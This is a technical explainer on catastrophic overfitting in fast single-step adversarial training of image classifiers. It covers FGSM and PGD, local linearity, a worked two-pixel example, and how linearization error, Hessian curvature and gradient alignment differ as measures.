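# Local linearity, curvature and gradient misalignment as explanations of catastrophic overfitting

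## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure that can occur when an image classifier is trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. Adversarial examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still make the classifier give a wrong answer. The network can gain robustness to them for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose nearly all of it within one, while its accuracy on the single-step examples stays high or rises. A leading explanation is that the loss, as a function of the input image, becomes so strongly non-linear around the training images that the gradient at each image no longer points toward the most harmful change, so the network trains on attacks that do little harm.

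### The training objective

Adversarial training perturbs each training image so as to raise the loss, within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and then updates the weights on the perturbed image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses, a minimum over weights of an expected maximum over perturbations:

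$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $D$ for the distribution of the data, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$. For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of a given image can produce. The outer minimization chooses the weights that make the average of this maximum over the data as small as possible. The objective is appealing because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image produces a high loss, however it was found.

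The usual choice for $\Delta$ is the L-infinity ball,

$$\Delta=\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^d : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values in the image and the norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any one of them. In other words, every pixel value may move by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. Despite its name this perturbation ball is a cube, with the clean image at the centre and sides of length $2\epsilon$. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with $\epsilon=8/255$. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a photograph may then shift by eight of the 255 steps of the brightness scale.

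Nobody computes the inner maximum exactly in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, stress that the expectation stands outside the maximum, so each image poses a separate maximization problem. These problems are also non-concave, so the loss can have many local maxima inside the ball, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Finding the global maximum is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search for networks of useful size. The search would also have to be repeated after every weight update, because each update changes the loss surface and moves the maxima.

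In practice, adversarial training therefore uses an attack to approximate the maximum. The loss an attack reaches inside the ball cannot exceed the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the worst-case loss has fallen or because the attack has become worse at finding the worst case, and the training loss alone does not distinguish the two.

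### One gradient step or several

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the clean image and solves that easier problem exactly:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\big)$$

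The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ is taken with respect to the image, not the weights. Only the signs of its components matter. A pixel value with a large derivative and a pixel value with a tiny one both move by the full $\epsilon$, so the perturbation lands on a corner of the cube, unless some derivative is exactly zero. (Implementations also clip the perturbed image to the valid range of pixel values, a detail that the formulas here omit.)

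In a variant that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made popular, the attack first jumps to a random point $\eta$ in the ball, with every coordinate drawn uniformly from $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$, and takes its gradient step from there:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{RS}}=\Pi\big[\eta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, for which Wong and colleagues recommend $1.25\,\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ is projection back into the ball. When the ball is a cube, projection clips each coordinate to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. Researchers disagree about why the random start helps.

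Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move $N$ times with smaller steps:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi\big[\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta^{t},y;\theta)\big)\big]$$

PGD increases the loss; the "descent" in its name is on the negative of the loss. It can start at the clean image or at a random point, and a thorough attack runs it from several random points and keeps the result with the highest loss. FGSM is PGD with one full-sized step from the clean image, and FGSM with a random start is PGD with one step from a random point. With more steps, PGD recomputes the gradient at each new position, so it can change direction if the direction of steepest increase changes across the ball, whereas a single-step attack uses only the gradient at its starting point.

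This flexibility requires more computation, which can be measured in gradient computations per image for each weight update. Ordinary training needs one, for the weights. FGSM training needs a second, for the image, so one epoch takes as much computation as two epochs of standard training, as Wong and colleagues note. PGD training needs one for the weights and one for each attack step.

| Training method | Start of the attack | Steps | Gradient computations per image and update |
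|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no attack | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | clean image | 1 | 2 |
| FGSM with a random start | random point in the ball | 1 | 2 |
| PGD | clean image or random point | N | N + 1 |

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven gradient computations per weight update, while FGSM training needs two. This saving is the only reason to prefer a single step, but if single-step training produced equally robust networks, there would be little reason to use more steps.

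To judge whether it does, researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack at a stated $\epsilon$. The attack must be named because a weak one can miss harmful perturbations that a stronger one would find. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, and researchers prefer strong attacks for evaluation because they tighten that bound. A common choice is PGD with 50 steps from each of ten random starts. This takes 500 gradient computations per image, far too many to be practical inside a training loop.

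### A collapse that the training loss does not show

FGSM training had a poor reputation long before anyone described its failure in detail. Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained with it at large $\epsilon$ overfit to the FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD. They added that at small $\epsilon$ the loss is often linear enough within the ball for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, an observation that outlines the later explanation based on local linearity.

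Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training produces robust networks for a while, but then accuracy under PGD "suddenly and drastically drops to 0%", even on the training images. They named this event catastrophic overfitting. It can result from too large a step, an attack that starts at the clean image, some learning-rate schedules or too many epochs. In one run, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$. Accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

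When the collapse occurs, the network's accuracy against its own training attack jumps, so anyone who monitors only the training loss will mistake the collapse for progress. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack follows misleading gradients and misses perturbations that would succeed. Wong and colleagues suggest running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images at the end of each epoch, which takes little compute, and stopping if the accuracy has plunged. Stopping early preserves the robustness gained so far but gives up any that further training might have added.

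Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define catastrophic overfitting without reference to FGSM, using a weaker attack for training and a stronger one for testing. At some epoch, accuracy under the weaker attack suddenly rises while accuracy under the stronger one suddenly falls, on both training and test images. They conclude that the network overfits to the weaker attack, not to the training set. They also observe that a collapsed network rarely recovers by itself. Pan and Yao (2026) compare more than twenty fast adversarial training methods in *FastAT Benchmark* and still describe catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle in the field.

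Catastrophic overfitting is easily confused with robust overfitting, a milder and more familiar problem that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) describe in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point in training, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, robustness on test images slowly declines while robustness on training images keeps improving. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense, a gap between performance on training images and on unseen ones, and it occurs even when the training attack is PGD.

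To tell robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, researchers can attack the training images with something stronger than the training attack. After a catastrophic collapse, the stronger attack succeeds even on those images. Robust overfitting shows up only on test images, under the same attack used in training. Rice and colleagues add that FGSM training can suffer robust overfitting without ever collapsing. A theory of the collapse therefore has to explain why the training attack fails, rather than why robustness generalizes poorly to new images.

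### The explanation as four premises

Several accounts of the failing attack are possible. Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety: FGSM from the clean image changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in one direction or the other and never by an amount in between, so the network might learn to resist only those particular changes. The account based on local linearity, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion developed, looks instead at the quality of the approximation behind the single step. It comes apart into four premises:

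1. When the loss is nearly linear throughout the perturbation ball, one gradient step finds a perturbation that is nearly the worst.
2. In the course of single-step training, the loss ceases to be nearly linear in the ball.
3. Once that has happened, the single step misses the worst perturbation by a wide margin.
4. Training on perturbations that have become ineffective no longer maintains robustness.

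Only the claim that one step suffices when the loss is nearly linear is purely mathematical. FGSM solves the linearized problem exactly, so its error on the real problem can come only from the difference between the loss and its linear approximation. Experiments can show whether a given network's loss is nearly linear at a given point in training.

The claim that the loss stops being nearly linear during training is an empirical claim about how gradient descent changes the weights. The min-max objective does not imply it, and it could hold for only some networks, datasets or values of $\epsilon$.

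A non-linear loss does not by itself make the single-step attack fail, so the converse of the first premise is false. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, whose loss is a curved function of the input. That loss increases steadily with a single weighted sum of the pixel values, so its gradient changes in length across the ball but never in direction, and the corner that maximizes the linear approximation also maximizes the true loss. Curvature makes the attack fail only if it moves the maximum elsewhere, and whether it does so in a collapsed network has to be measured.

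The last premise has a mathematical background but is not itself a theorem. Mądry and colleagues justify adversarial training with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization. For a continuously differentiable loss, it implies that the weight gradient computed at a worst-case perturbation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. They concede that its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, whose standard components are not differentiable everywhere and whose training uses only approximate maxima. More importantly, the theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations that do not maximize the loss, but this does not prove that training on them must make robustness disappear.

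There is even some evidence against the premise that training on ineffective attacks leaves a network vulnerable to PGD. Wong and colleagues took the success of FGSM with a random start to mean that rough approximations of the inner maximum are good enough for training. The premise is plausible only if "ineffective" means that the perturbations hardly raise the loss, not merely that PGD would have found better ones. Adversarial training then differs little from ordinary training on slightly altered images, and ordinary training does not produce networks that withstand PGD. How weak an attack can become before robustness is lost is an empirical question.

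Even if all four premises are true, they do not explain why the loss surface became non-linear. A failing attack may also increase the non-linearity that made it fail. A bend in the surface that lowers the loss at the FGSM perturbation but leaves it high elsewhere in the ball reduces the training loss, so further updates can deepen the bend. This feedback loop would fit both the speed of the collapse and the rarity of recovery, but it would also make the first cause hard to identify. If non-linearity and the loss of robustness appear in the same epoch, the timing alone does not show which came first, or whether another change in the network caused both.

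## When one gradient step finds the worst perturbation

The idea that a single step suffices when the loss is nearly linear comes from the paper that introduced FGSM, where it was part of an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. In a linear model with weights $w$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ with the same sign as its weight, the output increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average absolute weight. Each change may be invisible, but the total grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon=8/255$, it is about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random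 signs mostly cancel, and if all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical total is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.

The same cancellation makes random noise a poor substitute for an attack in training. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with $\epsilon=0.25$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, an ordinarily trained network of theirs misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on random noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, whereas FGSM training brought the rate down to 17.9%. (These are errors under FGSM, so they don't rule out gradient masking.)

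The claim that too much linearity explains adversarial examples is compatible with the claim that too little explains the collapse of adversarial training. A linear loss can be easy to attack, but the strongest attack on it is also easy to find, and adversarial training depends on finding it.

### The linearized problem and its exact solution

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$ at the clean image. The first-order approximation of the loss is

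$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta .$$

Only $g\cdot\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ depends on the perturbation, so maximizing the approximation means making this sum as large as possible while every $|\delta_i|$ stays at or below $\epsilon$. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, which splits the problem into $d$ problems with one variable each. The product $g_i\delta_i$ cannot exceed $\epsilon|g_i|$, and it reaches that value at $\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Putting the coordinates together gives the FGSM perturbation and its gain:

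$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

On the linearized loss, PGD with a thousand steps could not beat FGSM.

The L1 norm of the gradient appears because the perturbation is limited in the L-infinity norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the general rule relating the two norms. For example, a limit on the L2 norm gives a step along the gradient itself and a gain of $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. They also correct the estimate of how vulnerability grows with the input dimension $d$. Standard initialization shrinks the typical weight as $1/\sqrt{d}$ to keep signals a stable size from layer to layer, so the first-order gain grows as $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$. They prove this for a wide class of networks at initialization and find in experiments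 that the dependence on dimension persists through training, though stronger regularization weakens it.

Their analysis also shows that, to first order, training on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss is the same as adding a penalty of $(\epsilon/2)\|g\|_1$ to the clean loss. With FGSM examples alone, the penalty doubles to $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. While the approximation holds, training therefore shrinks the input gradient $g$, which limits how much any small perturbation can raise the loss.

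### How large the error can be

For a loss that is twice continuously differentiable, the next term of the Taylor expansion measures how far the linear approximation goes wrong:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

$H$ is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, then

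$$\left|\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\right|\le\tfrac12\,|\lambda|\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion omit the factor of one half from the expansion. The mistake does not affect their argument, which depends only on the error growing with the squared length of the perturbation.

The inequality bounds only the second-order term. Taylor's theorem extends it to a bound on the whole linearization error, which is the absolute difference between the true loss and its first-order prediction. If $\Lambda$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere in the perturbation ball, not just at its centre, then this error is at most $\frac12\Lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$ for every allowed perturbation.

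The length $\|\delta\|_2$ depends heavily on dimension. A full sign step moves all $d$ coordinates by $\epsilon$, so its L2 length is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon=8/255$, that is $0.0314\times55.4\approx1.74$. The squared length is about 3.02, so the linearization error can be as large as $1.51\,\Lambda$. If the maximum curvature $\Lambda$ is 1, this error can be of the same order as 2.30, the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the same $\epsilon$ gives a sign step a length of 12.2.

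Two guarantees follow. The true loss at the FGSM point can fall short of its prediction by at most $\frac12\Lambda d\epsilon^2$, and the true loss at the best point can exceed its own prediction by at most the same amount. Since FGSM has the highest prediction of all, its loss is within $\Lambda d\epsilon^2$ of the true maximum. FGSM is also certain to raise the loss whenever the predicted gain exceeds the largest possible error:

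$$\epsilon\|g\|_1>\tfrac12\,\Lambda\,d\,\epsilon^2,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\|g\|_1}{d}>\tfrac12\,\Lambda\,\epsilon .$$

The left side of the second form is the average absolute derivative per pixel value. A larger $\epsilon$ is riskier because doubling it doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the possible error. FGSM training also shrinks the gradient, so the guarantee weakens as the network becomes more robust, unless the curvature shrinks too.

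Both guarantees are pessimistic, because the error reaches its limit only if the perturbation lies along the direction of greatest curvature. In 3,072 dimensions, a random corner of the cube is mostly perpendicular to any one direction, although the FGSM corner is not random. The bound also cannot account for jumps in the gradient. Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so their outputs are linear within each of many regions of the input space. The gradient jumps at the borders between these regions, where the Hessian does not exist.

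Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore tested whether the length of the perturbation still matters in ReLU networks. They took corner perturbations at $\epsilon=8/255$ and set varying fractions of the coordinates to zero, which reduces the L2 length but keeps the largest change to any pixel value at $\epsilon$. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, the linearization error depended strongly on the L2 length, both in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and in one trained with PGD. The error was much larger for FGSM perturbations, which maximize the first-order increase in loss, than for random corners.

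### An example with two pixels

A loss with two inputs is enough to show how the step goes wrong. Let $\epsilon=1$ and suppose that moving the pixels by $d_1$ and $d_2$ changes the loss by

$$d_1+0.2\,d_2-c\,d_1d_2 .$$

The number $c\ge0$ sets how strongly the pixels interact. The gradient at the clean image is $(1,\,0.2)$ for every $c$, so FGSM always moves to the corner $(1,1)$, where the linear approximation gives a gain of 1.2. The actual change there is $1.2-c$. The formula is linear in each pixel when the other is held fixed, so its maximum over the square lies at a corner, and we can find it by comparing the values at the four corners.

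| Corner | Change in loss, c = 0.1 | Change in loss, c = 0.5 | Change in loss, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), chosen by FGSM | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| (1, −1) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.3 | −1.7 | −3.2 |

With $c=0.1$, the surface is slightly curved and FGSM still picks the best corner. With $c=2$, it picks a corner where the loss is 0.8 lower than at the clean image, although the loss at $(1,-1)$ is 2.8 higher. The best corner changes at $c=0.2$, where $1.2-c=0.8+c$.

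The switch happens because of the second pixel. Its derivative, $0.2-c\,d_1$, is positive at the clean image, but if $c$ exceeds 0.2, it becomes negative once the first pixel has moved far enough. FGSM has fixed both signs by then, but PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change them. For $c=2$ and steps of 0.25, PGD first moves in the same direction as FGSM, to $(0.25,\,0.25)$, where the second pixel's derivative is already $-0.3$. It then reverses the second pixel's direction and reaches $(1,-1)$ on its sixth step.

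The example also shows that the general bound can be tight. The Hessian has eigenvalues $c$ and $-c$, and the squared length of the step is 2, so the bound on the linearization error is $c$, which is also the actual error at $(1,1)$.

### The right signs are enough

FGSM can find the worst perturbation even when the loss is not locally linear. A constant gradient throughout the ball is sufficient, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion state, but it is also enough for each partial derivative to keep its sign throughout the ball, however much its size varies. From any allowed perturbation, one can then move the coordinates one at a time to the FGSM corner without lowering the loss at any step, so FGSM finds the maximum. In the two-pixel example, this condition holds for $c$ below 0.2, which is exactly where FGSM is right. Reviewing earlier work on the collapse in *Catastrophic overfitting can be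 induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) write that FGSM relies on local linearity and that a sudden increase in non-linearity makes it ineffective, which is too strong as a mathematical claim.

In logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ball even when the loss is far from linear. Suppose the classifier gets an image right with a margin of 2, measured in log-odds, and the worst allowed perturbation lowers the margin by 4. The loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, but the linear approximation predicts a rise to only 0.60. The linearization error is therefore about 1.5, three times the predicted increase.

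*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows which part of the curvature turns the gradient over a small step. If $v$ is the direction of the step, $Hv$ describes how the gradient changes along it. Only the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to the gradient turns it, while the rest changes its length. In logistic regression the perpendicular part is zero. When the gradient does turn, the FGSM perturbation stays the same unless some component of the gradient changes sign, and a sign change in a pixel whose derivative stays close to zero weakens the attack only slightly.

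For the same reason, the number of linear regions alone is a poor guide to whether FGSM will work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM example crosses many linear regions, more densely than a path in a random direction, and presents this as a refutation of the view that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The result does refute a literal reading of that view, in which the network is a single linear function around each image. But neighbouring regions may have almost the same gradient, so a path can cross hundreds of borders without changing the gradient signs that matter. Many of those signs can also flip at a single border.

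Choosing signs means choosing one of the $2^{3072}$ corners of the cube, and Wong and colleagues suspected that this restriction to corners was FGSM's weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD perturbations that they had pushed to corners. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, averaged over five runs, robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training without early stopping. Training only on corners therefore works well if the attack finds good ones.

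### Missing the maximum and failing to raise the loss

In the two-pixel example, FGSM misses the best corner once $c$ exceeds 0.2, but it still raises the loss as long as $c$ is below 1.2. At $c=0.5$ it achieves a gain of 0.7 out of a possible 1.3, so the network would still train on a harder example than the clean one. At $c=2$ the perturbed example is easier than the clean one, and the network does not train on the corner where the loss is high. A large gap between the PGD loss and the FGSM loss is not enough to distinguish these cases. That also requires comparing the FGSM loss with the clean loss, preferably image by image, since an average can hide images on which the attack lowers the loss.

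In collapsed networks, the attack lowers the loss on some training images. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) documents these images and links their number closely to the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues note that accuracy under FGSM sometimes exceeds accuracy on clean test images, which is possible only if the perturbation corrects some of the network's mistakes. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, calls the training attack a "no-op" after the collapse.

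An attack can fail to raise the loss because its step points in the wrong direction or is too long. In the two-pixel example with $c=2$, moving both pixels by the same amount $t$ changes the loss by $1.2t-2t^2$. The loss rises until $t=0.3$, returns to its clean value at $t=0.6$ and keeps falling. A shorter step in the same direction would have raised the loss, but by at most 0.18, whereas the best corner raises it by 2.8.

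Real networks show the same overshoot. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli scaled the FGSM perturbations of a collapsed network and found that accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and rose again beyond it. Teymourian and colleagues examined a collapsed network whose FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at $\epsilon=2/255$ but stayed high at $6/255$. A full FGSM step can therefore pass through a region of high loss and end beyond it.

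In the run that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli replayed batch by batch, the FGSM step pointed in the wrong direction before it began to overshoot. While accuracy under PGD was falling to zero, accuracy rose under perturbations of 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM length, and the three values were nearly the same. The FGSM direction had therefore become harmless, at least at the lengths they tried. Only after the model had lost its robustness did the 20% perturbation start to do more damage than the full one, a sign of overshooting.

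## Three measures of local non-linearity and how they differ

To test whether the loss stops being nearly linear during training, most researchers measure the linearization error, the curvature or the gradient alignment. If the loss is exactly linear throughout the perturbation ball, the error and the curvature are zero and the alignment is one. Otherwise, the three measures depend on different properties of the loss surface, so the same network can look nearly linear by one measure and strongly non-linear by another.

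### Linearization error

In symbols, the linearization error at a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$e(\delta)=\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|$$

Computing it takes one gradient at the clean image and one more evaluation of the loss. The result depends on the choice of $\delta$. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, remove the choice by taking the worst case over the ball:

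$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} e(\delta)$$

They search for this maximum with 50 steps of PGD, applied to $e$ instead of the loss. The gradient of $e$ with respect to $\delta$ is, up to sign, $\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta)-g$, so the search follows the change in the input gradient. It cannot start at the clean image because that change is zero there. The search takes about 51 gradient computations per image and, like any attack, yields only a lower bound on the maximum.

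The worst-case error also limits what any attack can achieve. From the definition of $\gamma$ and the triangle inequality, Qin and colleagues obtain, for every allowed $\delta$,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|g\cdot\delta|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

For the cross-entropy loss, $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term. Qin and colleagues show that $|g\cdot\delta|$ is at most about $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, up to the error of a quadratic approximation, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. With $p_y$ close to 1 and $\gamma=0.01$, the first-order change in the loss cannot exceed about 0.14. This limit exists because cross-entropy is never negative. A steep straight line through a point with low loss would soon cross zero in one direction, so a steep loss must curve there. A small $\gamma$ therefore indicates that the loss is flat as well as nearly linear, which means $\gamma$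 does not separate robustness from linearity.

A cheaper variant needs no input gradient. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, draw two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the ball and a random point between them, $x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b$. They then compare the loss at $x_c$ with the value on the straight line between the other two:

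$$\big|\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|$$

For a smooth loss and a small ball, this is approximately $\frac12\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the absolute value of $(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b)$, the second-order change along the segment. Computing it takes three loss evaluations. It does not use the clean image or its gradient, so it does not measure the error of the approximation FGSM relies on.

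### Curvature

The usual measure of curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian $H$ at the clean image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, for example, average it over 100 training images. "Largest" can refer to the signed or the absolute value, and the sign matters for FGSM. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalue along the FGSM direction $(1,1)$ is $-c$, and this negative curvature makes the loss lower than the linear prediction. The largest signed eigenvalue can be zero even when a large negative eigenvalue makes the attack fail.

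Building the full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,072 Hessian-vector products, one for each column. A standard shortcut is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $H$ and rescales it until it settles on the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate each product by a finite difference of gradients:

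$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)}{h}$$

Each new direction $z$ requires one gradient computation in addition to the one at the clean image. The step $h$ is deliberately finite, to measure how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood of the image rather than at a single point.

Their training penalty, CURE, uses just one direction. It is the squared length of the change in the gradient,

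$$\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2},$$

and takes two gradient computations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the sign direction because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is greatest. The cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector averaged 0.43 in an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

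It is less clear how far into the ball CURE's step goes. For CIFAR-10, the final step length $h$ is 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this step moves each of them by 6.9/255, close to a full FGSM step at $\epsilon=8/255$. But the CURE paper gives the range as 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would change each value by less than 3% of one brightness level. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that CURE compares the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM point, which fits the longer step.

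### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the mean cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\sim U\big([-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d\big)$$

Measuring gradient alignment with one random point per image takes two gradient computations. The typical L2 distance of such a point from the image is $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, or 1.00 for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, while the corner that FGSM reaches is 1.74 away. In 3,072 dimensions, the random offset is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Gradient alignment therefore samples almost none of the line along which FGSM moves, which is the only line CURE samples.

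The table also includes the FGSM–PGD cosine, which researchers often plot beside gradient alignment. "Gradients" means the number of gradient computations per image, and $k$ is a positive constant.

| Measure | Where it samples the ball | Cost per image | Effect of multiplying the loss by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization error at one perturbation | clean image and one chosen point | 1 gradient, 1 further loss value | times k |
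| Worst-case linearization error | clean image and the worst point found | about 51 gradients with 50 steps | times k |
| Three-point error | two random points and one between them | 3 loss values | times k |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | clean image, or points at distance h | 1 gradient plus 1 per product | times k |
| CURE | clean image and a point along the gradient signs | 2 gradients | times k² |
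| Gradient alignment | clean image and a random point | 2 gradients | none |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | the end points of two attacks | 1 gradient for FGSM, N for PGD | none |

If a measure contains an input gradient, using it as a training penalty takes more compute than only measuring it, because the weight update has to differentiate through that gradient.

### Where the measures disagree

Multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change FGSM or PGD, since both use only the signs of the gradient. It does not change gradient alignment either, but it multiplies the linearization error and the curvature by the same constant. The scale of the loss changes as a network learns, so a drop in curvature between epochs may only mean that the loss and all its derivatives have shrunk. Dividing the linearization error by the predicted gain $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ would remove its dependence on the scale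 of the loss.

Ignoring scale also has a drawback. If the loss is almost flat throughout the ball, its gradients may be tiny and point in unrelated directions. Gradient alignment is then close to zero, even though no perturbation changes the loss enough to matter.

The three measures give different results for logistic regression. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, the linearization error at the worst perturbation was about 1.5. If all the weights have the same absolute value and $\epsilon=8/255$, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about 0.56. Gradient alignment is exactly one, which in this case correctly indicates that FGSM finds the worst perturbation.

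The same curvature can also produce very different linearization errors, because the ball is a cube, which extends much further along its diagonals than along its axes. Suppose the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 10, and $\epsilon=8/255$. If the eigenvector involves only one pixel value, the worst-case linearization error is 0.005. If the eigenvector is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the worst-case error is 15.1.

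Sampling random points in the ball would hardly reveal the difference, because this eigenvalue contributes an average error of 0.0016 at a random point, wherever its eigenvector points. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their penalty with the one from Qin and colleagues, they saved time by replacing the latter's search for the worst point with a single random point. This change makes Qin and colleagues' penalty much less sensitive to non-linearity.

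### The gradient in a quadratic model

The relation between curvature and gradient alignment becomes explicit if the loss is quadratic within the ball. The gradient at an offset $\eta$ is then

$$\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)=g+H\eta,$$

and its cosine with the original gradient is

$$\frac{g\cdot(g+H\eta)}{\|g\|_2\,\|g+H\eta\|_2}.$$

Only the size and direction of $H\eta$ relative to $g$ matter. For uniform noise, the typical size follows from the variance of each coordinate, which is $\epsilon^2/3$. The coordinates are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[\eta\eta^\top]=(\epsilon^2/3)I$, and

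$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\eta\|_2^2=\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\mathbb{E}[\eta\eta^\top]\,H\big)=\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\|H\|_F^2=\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i^2 .$$

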